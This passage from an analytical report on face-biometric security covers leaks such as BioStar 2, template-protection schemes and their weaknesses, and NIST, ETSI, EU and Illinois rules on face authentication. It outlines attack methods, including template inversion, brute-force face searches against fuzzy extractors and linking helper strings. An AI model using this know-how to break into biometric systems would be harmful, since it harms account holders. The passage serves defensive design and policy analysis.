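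vpnMentor, whose parent company sells privacy software, suggested that the leak might affect tens of millions of people. It also pointed out that BioStar 2 connects to AEOS, an access system with over 5,700 client organisations. The maker of AEOS replied in Nedap's *AEOS Suprema clarification* (2019) that its product connects only to copies of BioStar 2 on customers' own servers, and not to the cloud version that leaked. The 5,700 organisations are therefore not a count of victims.

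Suprema's president said that the incident involved a limited number of cloud customers and that investigators had found no sign of anyone downloading the data. In Biometric Update's *Suprema issues statement on biometric records exposure*, Rotem objected that nobody had asked where his team had connected from, so the investigators could not tell his team's access from anyone else's. Nobody showed that criminals had misused the data, but misuse would be hard to trace because a copied face doesn't show where it came from.

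The company also said that nobody could reconstruct a complete fingerprint or face from the templates in the files (Ingersoll, 2019, *Suprema Says Biometric Data Not at Risk, Contradicting Regulator*). Belgium's data protection authority had just announced that the breach compromised fingerprints and identifying images of about 2,000 employees of the staffing agency Adecco. Adecco confirmed that staff data were affected, according to Bloomberg's *Adecco Says Data of Belgian Staff Affected by Suprema Leak*. Even if Suprema were right, an attacker could often use template inversion to produce an image that the matcher accepts, without reconstructing the complete fingerprint or face. If the database also held a user's photograph, the attacker wouldn't need to invert the template.

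Larger leaks have followed. According to TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach*, the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found 9,042,977 image files in August 2026 in an open database belonging to ClarityCheck, a service that looks up phone numbers and photographs. The pictures showed adults, teenagers and children. ClarityCheck closed the database quickly, and the pictures had not appeared for sale. Its customers upload photographs to check who someone is, so many of the people shown may never have dealt with the company and may have no account to cancel.

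The following month, IDScan, which checks identity documents, confirmed a breach after a seller offered 170 million documents for sale (McConvey, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*). Such documents pair a portrait with a name and date of birth, the combination the Amsterdam fraudster needed.

### What "revoking" a face can mean

Revoking a stolen face could mean that an account stops accepting it, that the service replaces the template it stores, or that the person gets a different face. The table compares a face with a password and with a security key, a small device that proves its identity by signing a login request.

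| | Password | Security key | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the link to the account | Yes | Yes | Yes, if there is another way to log in |
| Replace what the service stores | Yes | Yes | Only if the template depends on a replaceable key |
| Change the credential itself | Yes | Yes, with a new device | No |
| Use a different one at each service | Yes | Yes, the device creates separate keys | No |

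Deleting a stolen template and enrolling again does not help by itself, because the recogniser produces similar templates from all pictures of the same person. The new template will closely match the stolen one, and a picture rebuilt from the stolen template will probably still be accepted.

The last row matters most when someone enrols in many places. Suppose a person enrols her face with 20 services, each of which has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking in any year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one in ten years is

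$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%$$

If someone uses a different password for each of 20 services, a leaked password exposes one account, but a leaked face can be tried at all 20, even if they use different software. One aim of Shen and colleagues, who rebuild faces from templates, was for the rebuilt faces to also be accepted by recognisers not used in the attacker's training.

### Why a service cannot hash a face

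vpnMentor advised Suprema to store a hash of each fingerprint instead of the fingerprint itself. This is how a careful website stores passwords. A hash function turns the password into a scrambled value that nobody can practically turn back, and at each login the website hashes what the user types and compares the results. A thief who copies the database gets only the scrambled values.

Changing a single character of the password produces an unrelated hash, so the method cannot cope with the small differences between two pictures of one face. Rounding the numbers in the embedding does not solve this. Suppose the software applies a random rotation to the embedding and keeps only the sign of each of its 512 numbers, plus or minus. For two pictures whose embeddings are at an angle θ, each sign differs with probability

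$$\frac{\theta}{180^\circ}$$

Two pictures of the same person with a similarity of 0.75 are about 41 degrees apart, so 23% of the signs differ, or about 118 of 512. If the signs were independent, all 512 would match about once in 10⁵⁸ logins. When pictures of two strangers are at right angles, about 256 signs differ. The system has to accept 118 differences and reject 256, but comparing hashes only shows whether there are any differences at all.

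### Templates with a replaceable key

ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard for protecting biometric data, sets three aims for a stored template. Irreversibility means that nobody can recover the original biometric data from the template. Unlinkability means that nobody can tell whether templates in two databases belong to the same person. Renewability means that the service can cancel a template and make a new one from the same face, and the two templates will not match.

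One approach is to transform each embedding with a key that the service can change. PolyProtect, a published method of this kind, takes five numbers of the embedding at a time and combines them into one:

$$p_1=c_1v_1^{e_1}+c_2v_2^{e_2}+c_3v_3^{e_3}+c_4v_4^{e_4}+c_5v_5^{e_5}$$

Each person has a different key, made up of the coefficients *c*, which are whole numbers between −50 and 50, and the exponents *e*, which are the numbers 1 to 5 in some order. At login the software transforms the new embedding with that person's key and compares the result with the stored transformed embedding, so it never has to store the original.

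If the groups of five do not overlap, 512 numbers become 103, and infinitely many embeddings would give the same result. A thief therefore cannot recover the exact original, but only needs an embedding that points in nearly the same direction. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, searched for one with standard optimisation software. Earlier tests had tried to minimise the straight-line distance between the embedding's transformed version and the stolen template. The new attack compared only their directions and did much better.

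The researchers then used the attack to choose better keys. Their program picks a key at random, attacks the resulting template and tries another key if the attack succeeds. These are the results for one network, with overlapping groups and a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, for an attacker who has stolen the keys too:

| Pictures | Attacks that succeed, random keys | Attacks that succeed, selected keys | Owners rejected, random keys | Owners rejected, selected keys |
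|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled photographs | 98.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Phone videos | 99.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Infrared videos in a car | 99.2% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 5.8% |

Finding a good key for the controlled photographs took about half an hour per person and an average of 442 failed attempts. The protection has also been demonstrated only against the attack used to select the keys. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues describe their attack as the strongest discovered so far, but earlier tests had made PolyProtect look safer than it was.

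*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* tests a different attack, in which a network trained on protected templates produces embeddings that an image generator turns into faces. The table shows how often three recognisers, set to an FMR of 1 in 100, accepted these faces.

| Stolen template | Rebuilt faces accepted |
|---|---|
| Unprotected | 67% to 91% |
| MLP-Hash, with one key for everybody | 55% to 72% |
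| SlerpFace | 8% to 15% |
| PolyProtect | 6% to 15% |

A fourth recogniser, MobileFace, accepted between 50% and 98%. This is weak evidence because MobileFace also accepted 67% of the faces that an older method rebuilt from MLP-Hash templates, while the other three recognisers accepted less than 1%.

MLP-Hash is meant to give every user a separate key. Using one key for everybody made the attack easier because the network had to learn to undo only one transformation. But a service may have good reason to share a key. *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026) aims to help aid agencies detect people who enrol twice to collect a double share. If every enrolment has its own key, someone who enrols twice looks like two people. Separate keys would also hide the resemblance between dozens of selfies from one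 bank fraudster.

The researchers found three ways of choosing a shared PolyProtect key that still resisted their optimisation attack. The MLP-Hash result is a reason to also test shared keys against trained networks. A shared key is also harder to replace, because changing it means making new templates for everyone.

### Fuzzy extractors

A fuzzy extractor corrects the differences between two pictures so that the service can use a hash after all. In the simplest version, the software turns the enrolled face into a string of bits *w*, then picks a random codeword *c*. Codewords are strings chosen to be so different from one another that software can recognise one even after some of its bits have changed. The service stores a hash of *c* and the helper string

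$$h=w\oplus c$$

where ⊕ puts a 1 wherever two strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree. At login the new picture gives a slightly different string *w′*, and

$$w'\oplus h=c\oplus(w\oplus w')$$

This is the codeword with an error wherever the two pictures differ. If there are few enough errors, the software corrects them, recovers *c* and checks its hash. The service can replace the stored record by choosing a new codeword.

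Correcting 118 errors in 512 bits takes up so much of the string that even a perfect code would leave room for a secret of only about 114 bits, and practical codes leave less. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues ruled out this family of methods for their aid project because the methods have known accuracy problems and are difficult to integrate.

However, a thief can run a large collection of faces through the software on his own computer until one matches, instead of guessing the secret bit by bit. At an FMR of 1 in a million he needs about a million faces, so the protection is no stronger than a six-digit PIN without a limit on guesses. At 100 faces a second, the search would take less than three hours. Once a face matches, he knows *c* and can calculate *w* exactly. The same attack works on any protected template if the thief has everything he needs to test a guess, as he does with PolyProtect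 once he has stolen the key.

Helper strings can also reveal that two accounts belong to the same person. With the most common kind of code, combining two codewords gives another codeword. If two services use the same code and the same bits, a thief can combine their helper strings:

$$h_1\oplus h_2=(c_1\oplus c_2)\oplus(w_1\oplus w_2)$$

For one person the result is close to a codeword, but for two strangers it usually isn't. Designers can prevent this by having each service shuffle the bits differently.

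### Encrypted matching and storage on the device

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. To compare two encrypted embeddings, the server multiplies their 512 numbers pair by pair and adds up the products, which gives an encrypted similarity score. A thief who copies only the database learns nothing useful, and the service can replace the stored data by encrypting them with a new key. Unlike transformed templates, encrypted ones give the same accuracy as the originals, apart from small rounding errors.

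This method slows computation and requires someone to guard a decryption key. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues decided against it for aid work because nobody can guarantee a safe place for the key in a crisis zone. A thief who takes both the key and the database can recover the original templates. Bassit and colleagues showed that whoever decrypts the scores may also be able to recover a template from them.

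Some services split each template between servers instead. This gives limited protection, because part of an embedding still points in roughly the same direction as the whole. *Realistic Face Reconstruction* reports that its rebuilt faces fooled a recogniser 32.5% of the time when less than 30% of the embedding had leaked. Other systems disguise the picture before the recogniser processes it but leave the embedding unprotected. Against four of these, the attack's average success rate was 68% to 84%, about the same as against ordinary recognisers.

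A service can avoid holding faces if each user's device does the matching. After a match, the device signs the login request, as in Windows Hello. The service stores only a public key, which it uses to check the signature and which is useless to a thief. BioStar 2's customers could similarly have stored face templates on employees' badges. An attacker would then have to steal badges or phones one at a time.

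On-device matching requires the service to trust the device. Anyone who can add a face to the phone, or swap its templates, can log in as the owner. The service can't search for duplicate enrolments, and a user who loses the phone needs another way to prove who she is. On-device matching also doesn't help a bank verify a new customer's identity.

### Was the face ever a secret?

After the BioStar 2 breach, vpnMentor warned that it could affect people for the rest of their lives. *Belgian DPA to Further Investigate Data Breach*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, reports that David Stevens of the Belgian data protection authority said victims can change a password but not a fingerprint or a face. The Office of US Sen. Mark R. Warner (2019) described the data as "permanently identifiable". Warner also wrote to the US border agency about the theft of tens of thousands of travellers' face images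 in June 2019.

The opposing view is that a face was never a secret, because everyone who meets a person sees it, so security has to come from proof that the live person is present. This view also appears in NIST's identity guidelines. If it is right, a leaked portrait is no more alarming than a leaked telephone number.

An attacker's chance of success with a copied face is roughly the chance that he has a usable picture multiplied by the chance that it passes both the matcher and the liveness check. If an employee's portrait is on the company website, the chance that the attacker has a usable picture is already close to 1, so another leaked photograph hardly changes it, and only a better liveness check will keep him out. For someone who has kept her face off the internet, the same leak could raise that chance from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and she cannot lower it again.

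Leaked data can also be more useful to an attacker than a public photograph. A copy of the enrolled picture, or one rebuilt from its template, usually matches better than a different picture of the same person. Infrared images of the kind that fooled Windows Hello are rarely on social media. Most of the biometric data in BioStar 2 were fingerprints, which are much less public than faces, so the argument that nothing secret was lost is weaker for them.

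This calculation covers only break-ins, but leaked face data can also cause harm that a liveness check doesn't prevent. BioStar 2 linked faces to names, home addresses and movements, and a stalker can use that link without logging in to anything. Templates can reveal a person's sex, age and race, and someone who holds two databases can use the templates to match a person's records across them.

For logins, then, the second view is the better guide to design. A system that relies on nobody having a picture of its users fails to protect most people from the start. A leak can still do harm when a system requires proof of live presence, because photographs and injected video sometimes get past liveness checks. Even after a company replaces a broken liveness check, an attacker can try the leaked face on whichever service the person uses that has the weakest check.

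### Cloaking photographs before they are published

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) tried to make public photographs less useful for face recognition. Their program, *Fawkes*, makes small changes to a person's photographs before she posts them. The changes are an adversarial attack by the person in the picture. They move each photograph's embedding towards somebody else's, but the photograph looks almost the same to her friends. If a company trains a recogniser on these cloaked photographs, the recogniser learns the wrong embedding for her face and should fail to recognise her in an ordinary photograph.

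Cloaking also makes it harder to rebuild a face from a leaked embedding, but doesn't prevent it. When *Realistic Face Reconstruction* started from cloaked photographs, three recognisers accepted 19% to 47% of the rebuilt faces, compared with 66% to 94% for ordinary photographs. The test used medium-strength cloaking, and stronger cloaking would be easier to see.

Radiya-Dixit, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. A user cloaks a picture once, before posting it, but a company that copies the picture can keep it and wait for a better recogniser. The cloak therefore has to fool every future network, including ones whose developers have studied it. The researchers found that newer recognisers could overcome cloaks made for older ones. A company could also use the public cloaking program to cloak pictures itself,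 then train a network to recognise people despite the changes.

An improved version of the cloaking program protects only new photographs, because the user cannot alter copies that others already hold. Friends or employers who post uncloaked pictures of the user weaken the protection further.

Stolen templates have the same problem. When the stronger attack on PolyProtect appeared in 2026, a service could choose better keys and make new templates, but a thief who had already copied the old templates and their random keys could use the attack on them.

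## NIST and European rules: conditions for deploying face authenticators

A service that leaks its users' face data can replace its software and keys but not their faces, so regulators limit what a face match may prove by itself. The most detailed limits are in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). US federal agencies must follow the guidelines, and companies can have their services certified against them. One volume covers logging in to an existing account, and another covers identity proofing, in which a new user proves who they are. NIST distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"), and several of its limits on face recognition are only recommendations.

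### A face needs a second factor

For logins, NIST allows face recognition only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret. NIST's reasons are that the false match rate (FMR) does not account for deliberate impersonation, faces are not secret, and few products can revoke a stolen template. The table lists the main requirements for logins.

| Requirement | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
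|---|---|---|
| A physical authenticator as well as the face | A stranger with a copied photo or a rebuilt face | A thief, relative or twin who has the victim's phone |
| An FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group | Chance matches, and software that is worse for some groups | Deliberate fakes |
| Presentation attack detection (PAD) | Photos, screens and masks | Kinds of fake that testers did not try |
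| A limit on consecutive failures | Guessing, and attacks that need thousands of answers | Attacks that work within a few attempts |
| A non-biometric alternative for every user | Wrongful rejection, and pressure to hand over a face | An attacker who picks the weaker method |
| For matching on a server, proof that the camera or device is genuine | Fake cameras and injected video | A genuine device under an attacker's control |
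| Deletion of the login picture after use | Leaks of new face images | Leaks of stored templates |

The requirement for a physical authenticator does most to limit the damage from a leaked face, because a thief who has copied a database of templates would also need each victim's phone. Amazon's example of a login with a badge and a face match would meet this requirement only if the badge proved that it held a secret, rather than just presenting a number that anyone can copy. NIST also requires users to show their face separately for the login, even if they have just used it to unlock the phone, so someone who picks up an unlocked phone cannot immediately access the account.

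### Error rates and attempts

NIST now limits false matches to 1 in 10,000, down from 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. The new limit applies to each demographic group, with one fixed threshold for everybody. The algorithm in Grother's talk had a false match rate of 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65, about 140 times the limit. Raising the threshold would reduce false matches but increase wrongful rejections in every group. NIST recommends keeping these below 5% for logins.

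The rules for identity proofing are stricter. The system may wrongly reject at most 1 genuine applicant in 100, and no group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. Testers will find such a small gap hard to measure. If they expect λ false matches, chance alone typically moves the count by about √λ. For a 25% difference to be twice that size,

$$0.25\,\lambda=2\sqrt{\lambda}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=64$$

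At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, this takes about 640,000 independent comparisons in each group. An early draft of the FIDO Alliance's test rules, from 2017, set a minimum of 245 test subjects. That many people form 29,890 pairs, which would produce about three false matches at this rate.

The choice of demographic groups also matters. NIST names sex and skin tone, plus age for identity proofing, but not region of birth. A test could hide a high false match rate among elderly women from one region if it averages over all women or compares those elderly women mainly with people unlike them.

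NIST allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the system has PAD that meets its requirements. After that, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and the system switches off face login after 50 failures, or 100 with PAD. If a hundred strangers each tried once, the chance of at least one getting in would be about 1%. The limit stops the template-recovery attack that uses yes-or-no answers, but might not stop the attack on Rekognition, which needs only 100 scores. The limit counts consecutive failures, so the count can restart whenever the owner logs in.

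The higher limit for systems with PAD is questionable. NIST recommends that fewer than 7% of fakes get past the matcher and the liveness check together, a measure called the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). If each attempt with a fake had a 7% chance, independently of the others, ten attempts would succeed with probability

$$1-0.93^{10}\approx 52\%$$

The real figure is probably lower, because repeated attempts with the same photograph are not independent. Still, although PAD makes each fake less likely to work, the looser limit offsets some of that benefit when an attacker can vary his fakes.

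### Proving identity from a distance

The fraud at ABN AMRO happened at enrolment, when the victims had no phone registered with the bank to serve as a second factor. For remote identity proofing, NIST makes the 7% limit mandatory. Providers must also check for virtual cameras, emulated phones, and rooted or jailbroken phones. They must analyse every image and video for signs of forgery, test their detectors on known fakes, and give clients the detectors' miss rates on request. NIST recommends but does not require proof that the images came from a genuine camera.

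On a video call, staff must ask the applicant to do unpredictable things, such as move an object between the camera and their face. The software allegedly used in Murcia might not have handled that well. NIST acknowledges that liveness checks and live document capture are "not sufficient to address all possible cases" of injected or forged media.

Applicants must also photograph their documents during the session, and the software must check that a physical document is present. A fraudster with only a scan, like those the supposed landlord in Amsterdam collected, would have to forge a document or inject a picture of one. But automated checks may accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. If the British fraudster's 90 applications had faced a check that just met this standard, about nine altered passports would have passed. Reading the document's chip avoids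 this problem, and the 10% limits do not apply to it.

NIST sets no error limit for detecting morphs, so someone with a morphed passport can pass all of these checks.

After someone passes identity proofing, the provider must send a notice to a verified postal address or phone number explaining how to dispute the enrolment. NIST lists such notices among its countermeasures to identity theft, along with face comparison and PAD. They help only if they reach the victim, and the Amsterdam man's envelopes of debit cards and PINs suggest that he could get hold of the bank's post.

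A provider may also search its existing users for the applicant's face to find duplicate accounts. At most 1 search in 1,000 may produce a false match, and a person must review any match before the provider rejects the applicant. NIST gives twins as an example of applicants the search could wrongly flag.

### European tests due by the end of 2026

Some of Europe's most specific testing duties apply to qualified trust service providers, which are supervised companies that issue certificates for legally binding electronic signatures under the EU's eIDAS regulation. TS 119 461, a standard from the European standards organisation ETSI (2025), sets out how they should verify applicants. A remote applicant who relies on an identity document must appear on live video rather than submit a still selfie. The provider must check for presentation attacks, artificially generated faces and injected video.

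By the end of 2026, an accredited laboratory must have tested the provider's defences against injection attacks under CEN/TS 18099 and its presentation attack detection (PAD) under ISO/IEC 19989-3. The laboratory must repeat both tests at least every two years. In October, *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) drew attention to the deadline.

The standard sets this deadline. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes the standard the legal reference for identity checks by these providers, but applies only from 19 August 2027. It also requires, by the same day, laboratory tests of how providers check physical documents. These tests address altered passports like those in the British case.

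ETSI sets no maximum error rate for PAD. Each provider chooses a target at least as good as industry best practice and updates it as threats change. ETSI reasons that the technology may improve quickly, so a fixed number could soon be too lenient. NIST's fixed 7% limit has that weakness, but a buyer can hold a provider to it without arguing about what best practice is. ETSI describes the danger of morphed photos but only recommends morph detection. Someone with a morphed passport might therefore obtain a certificate and sign contracts in his accomplice's name.

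ETSI and NIST also differ on where to compare the faces, because they address different tasks. ETSI requires remote providers to do it in an environment they control, since a stranger applying for a certificate may be a fraudster who controls his own phone, and the provider cannot trust a result from that phone. NIST recommends doing it on the user's device, because at a later login the phone belongs to a known customer who wants to keep others out.

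These ETSI duties do not cover a bank that is only opening an account. Draft standards under the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation would give banks common rules for documents, eIDAS credentials and other ways of signing up customers online (Liang, 2026, *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR*). For the EU's planned digital identity wallet, the French and German cybersecurity agencies want separate checks that the face is live and untampered, that the document is genuine and in the applicant's possession, and that the two match (ANSSI and BSI, *Remote identity proofing for EUDI*).

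### What a passed test means

Vendors often advertise that a laboratory has tested their product to ISO/IEC 30107-3. This standard describes how to test PAD and report the results but sets no pass mark, so a test can conform to it even if the product accepted every mask. A buyer therefore needs to see the error rates and which fakes the laboratory used.

NIST supplies a pass mark with its 7% limit, but a small test can meet it. If 42 attempts with one kind of fake all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 7%, because

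$$0.93^{42}\approx 0.047$$

Such a result cannot distinguish a product that lets through 5% of fakes from one that lets through 0.1%.

CEN/TS 18099 sets graded levels for injection tests. ETSI requires the "Substantial" level for baseline identity proofing and "High" for extended identity proofing. Persona (2026) announced in November that its software kit for Android apps had reached the High level. A bank that builds the kit into its Android app can rely on this as evidence for that app but not for its website, where an attacker could feed in video by a different route. Fraudsters can choose which of the two to use.

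A laboratory result is one part of a wider audit. *What is the ETSI TS 119 461 standard?*, by the French certification body LSTI, explains that LSTI's auditors use the error rates as technical evidence. *ETSI TS 119 461*, a guide by the vendor Innovatrics, cautions that adding another biometric check does not by itself bring a service up to the extended level, which also depends on staff procedures, records and exception handling. In the United States, the Kantara Initiative certifies services against NIST's guidelines and has added criteria for detecting injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

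ETSI requires providers to keep their defences up to date between the two-yearly tests, since face-swap software changes faster than that. But after an update, the software in use is no longer the version the laboratory examined. If a provider never updates, its certificate remains accurate but its product becomes increasingly weak.

### The AI Act's line between verification and identification

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates face verification much less strictly than remote identification, which searches for people in a database without their active involvement. Since February 2025 the Act has banned police from using live remote identification in public places, with some exceptions. It classes other remote identification as high-risk, but exempts systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The EU reasons that these systems affect fundamental rights less because they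 do not scan large numbers of people who have not agreed to take part.

High-risk systems must meet accuracy and cybersecurity requirements, including protection against adversarial examples and tampering with the training data. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the start of these duties for remote identification from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the new dates.

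A bank's face login is verification, so it falls outside these duties. The classification makes sense as a response to surveillance, but it excludes the systems that criminals have most reason to fool from the Act's explicit rule on adversarial examples. Those systems depend for protection on standards like ETSI's, financial regulation and data protection law.

### Who should hold the template

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. An embedding made to recognise somebody counts as biometric data, although a photograph alone does not. Consent must be freely given, so a service that relies on it has to offer a real alternative, which has the same effect as NIST's requirement for a non-biometric option.

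In 2024 the French data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, whether airports could use face recognition to move passengers along faster. The board responded with *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024), which covers security checkpoints, baggage drop-off, boarding and lounges (Riehle, 2024, *EDPB Opinion on Facial Recognition Technology at Airports*). The opinion compares four ways of storing face templates.

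| Where the template is | Who controls access | Can it comply with the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| With the passenger | The passenger | Yes, with safeguards |
| In a central database, encrypted | The passenger, who alone holds the key | Yes, with safeguards |
| On a central server at the airport | Airport staff | No |
| In the cloud, encrypted | The airline or its cloud company | No |

According to Passenger Terminal Today, the board found that only storage under the passenger's control could make up for how intrusive the processing was. Ravia and Hammer, two lawyers who summarised the opinion, say the board rejected the other arrangements largely because less invasive ones were available. Encryption was not enough when the airline also held the key.

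The opinion concerns airport queues, so it does not settle what a bank may do. A bank has a stronger reason to process faces than an airport trying to shorten queues, but it would still have to explain why it needs a central database if its customers' phones can do the matching.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 gives biometric data special protection partly because people can change a compromised social security number, but with biometrics, in the legislature's words, "once compromised, the individual has no recourse". The act requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face. They must also publish a deletion schedule and delete the data once they no longer need it, or within three years of the person's last contact with them.

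People can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. In 2023 the state's supreme court counted every scan as a separate violation. The hamburger chain White Castle, which scanned its workers' fingerprints, estimated that counting this way could cost it more than $17 billion. The legislature amended the law in 2024 so that each person can recover damages only once for repeated scans of the same kind.

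The law exempts banks covered by federal financial privacy rules, although they hold accounts that criminals want to reach. It also favors companies that keep templates on users' devices. In 2022 a state appeals court ruled for Apple because Face ID data stay on users' devices, under their control.

### A bank's choice: matching on a server or unlocking a key

A bank that wants its existing customers to log in by face can match faces on its own server, or it can have each customer's phone check the face and then sign the login request with a key stored on the phone.

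| | Face match on the bank's server | Key on the phone, unlocked by face |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker must obtain | A usable picture and a way past the liveness and injection checks | The phone, and a way past its face check or PIN |
| How far one attack scales | To every customer whose picture he has, and a database leak exposes all templates | Usually to one phone at a time |
| Who is wrongly refused | People whom the matcher or liveness check rejects | People without a suitable phone, or who have just lost theirs |
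| How a victim recovers | The bank blocks face login, but her face stays the same | The bank cancels the key and registers a new phone |

The most important difference between accepting a face alone and requiring a key stored on a phone is the scale of attack each allows. If attackers have pictures of 10,000 customers and 7% of their fakes get through, a server that accepts a face alone would let them into about 700 accounts after one attempt at each. They could do this from anywhere, but they would have to steal 10,000 phones to make the same number of attempts against keys stored on them.

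The bank could instead match faces on its server and also require a key stored on the phone, as NIST's rules would demand. An attacker would then need the phone, as he would if the phone did the matching, but the bank would still have a database of templates that could be stolen. A thief who has watched the owner type her PIN may be able to unlock her phone and add his own face. The one advantage of the server match is that it could still keep him out, because it compares his face with the bank's portrait of her. Without a server match, the bank can have the phone destroy the key whenever someone adds a new face.

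The phone option depends on hardware the bank did not choose. Many Android models in the Dutch test could be unlocked with a photograph. Android reduces this risk by letting only its strongest class of biometric check unlock a key held in secure hardware. On a phone with a weaker face check, the customer has to use a fingerprint or PIN.

When a phone rejects its owner's face, she can type her PIN instead, so a false rejection delays her by only a few seconds. A bank that matches faces on its server and just meets NIST's recommendation would reject up to 5,000 of 100,000 genuine login attempts a day. Most of those customers could try again, but the same people may fail repeatedly. The bank can at least study these failures, whereas a phone does not normally report how often its face check rejects older customers or people with dark skin.

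Keys also resist phishing better than faces do. An attacker could use a fake website to persuade a customer to show her face, then pass the video on to the bank. A properly designed key ties its signature to the real bank's site, so the attacker can't use the fake site to get a signature the bank would accept.

Recovery is the weakest part of the phone option. A customer who loses her phone also loses her key, so the bank must verify her another way. If a selfie is enough to register a new phone, an attacker can report the old one lost and pass the selfie check with an injected video. The account is then no safer than if the bank matched faces on its server. Some phones copy keys to other devices through the cloud, which makes recovery easier, but anyone who takes over the cloud account can obtain them. NIST therefore excludes such keys from its highest assurance level.

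For everyday logins, the key on the phone is better for most customers. The bank still needs to match faces on a server to open accounts remotely. When someone wants to replace a lost phone, the bank should ask for more than a selfie, such as a recovery code issued earlier or a visit to a branch.

### Arguments for and against face checks

Remote face checks let people open accounts without travelling to an office, which helps those who live far from a branch, work during its opening hours or cannot easily travel. Face unlock also makes it easy to use a key many times a day, so people no longer need passwords that they would choose badly and reuse. A PIN takes longer than face unlock and someone can watch the owner type it, though critics can fairly point out that the key provides most of the security and that a PIN would unlock it too. A phone that offers both lets the owner choose.

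Critics also object that face checks exclude people. NIST lists groups who may be unable to prove their identity in the usual way, including people with disabilities, older people, homeless people, people without a bank account and victims of identity theft. It recommends but does not require trusted referees, trained staff who can consider other evidence when the software fails. Someone who knows the applicant may also vouch for them. Referees are a good solution where they are available, but a company that moved online to save money has a reason to employ few of them.

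A company can compel people to use face authentication by giving them no alternative. NIST's requirement for an alternative solves this for logins, provided the alternative is not so slow that nobody would choose it. An attacker can also use physical force and hold a phone up to its owner's face. A PIN offers some protection because the owner has to cooperate, but a violent robber can demand the PIN too. Limits on transfers and a delay before large payments would protect victims whether the robber uses their face or their PIN. The law on police searches is unsettled, and US appeals courts have disagreed about whether officers can force a suspect to unlock a phone with a thumb.

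A bank might also use a successful face match to blame the customer for a fraudulent payment, although a match shows only that a picture scored above the threshold. EU payment law partly protects the customer, because a record that someone used her login is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment. A fraudster might instead use a stolen passport to open an account. The passport's owner was never the bank's customer and may first hear of the account from the police or a debt collector. NIST requires identity services to provide an easily found complaints process and check that it resolves problems.
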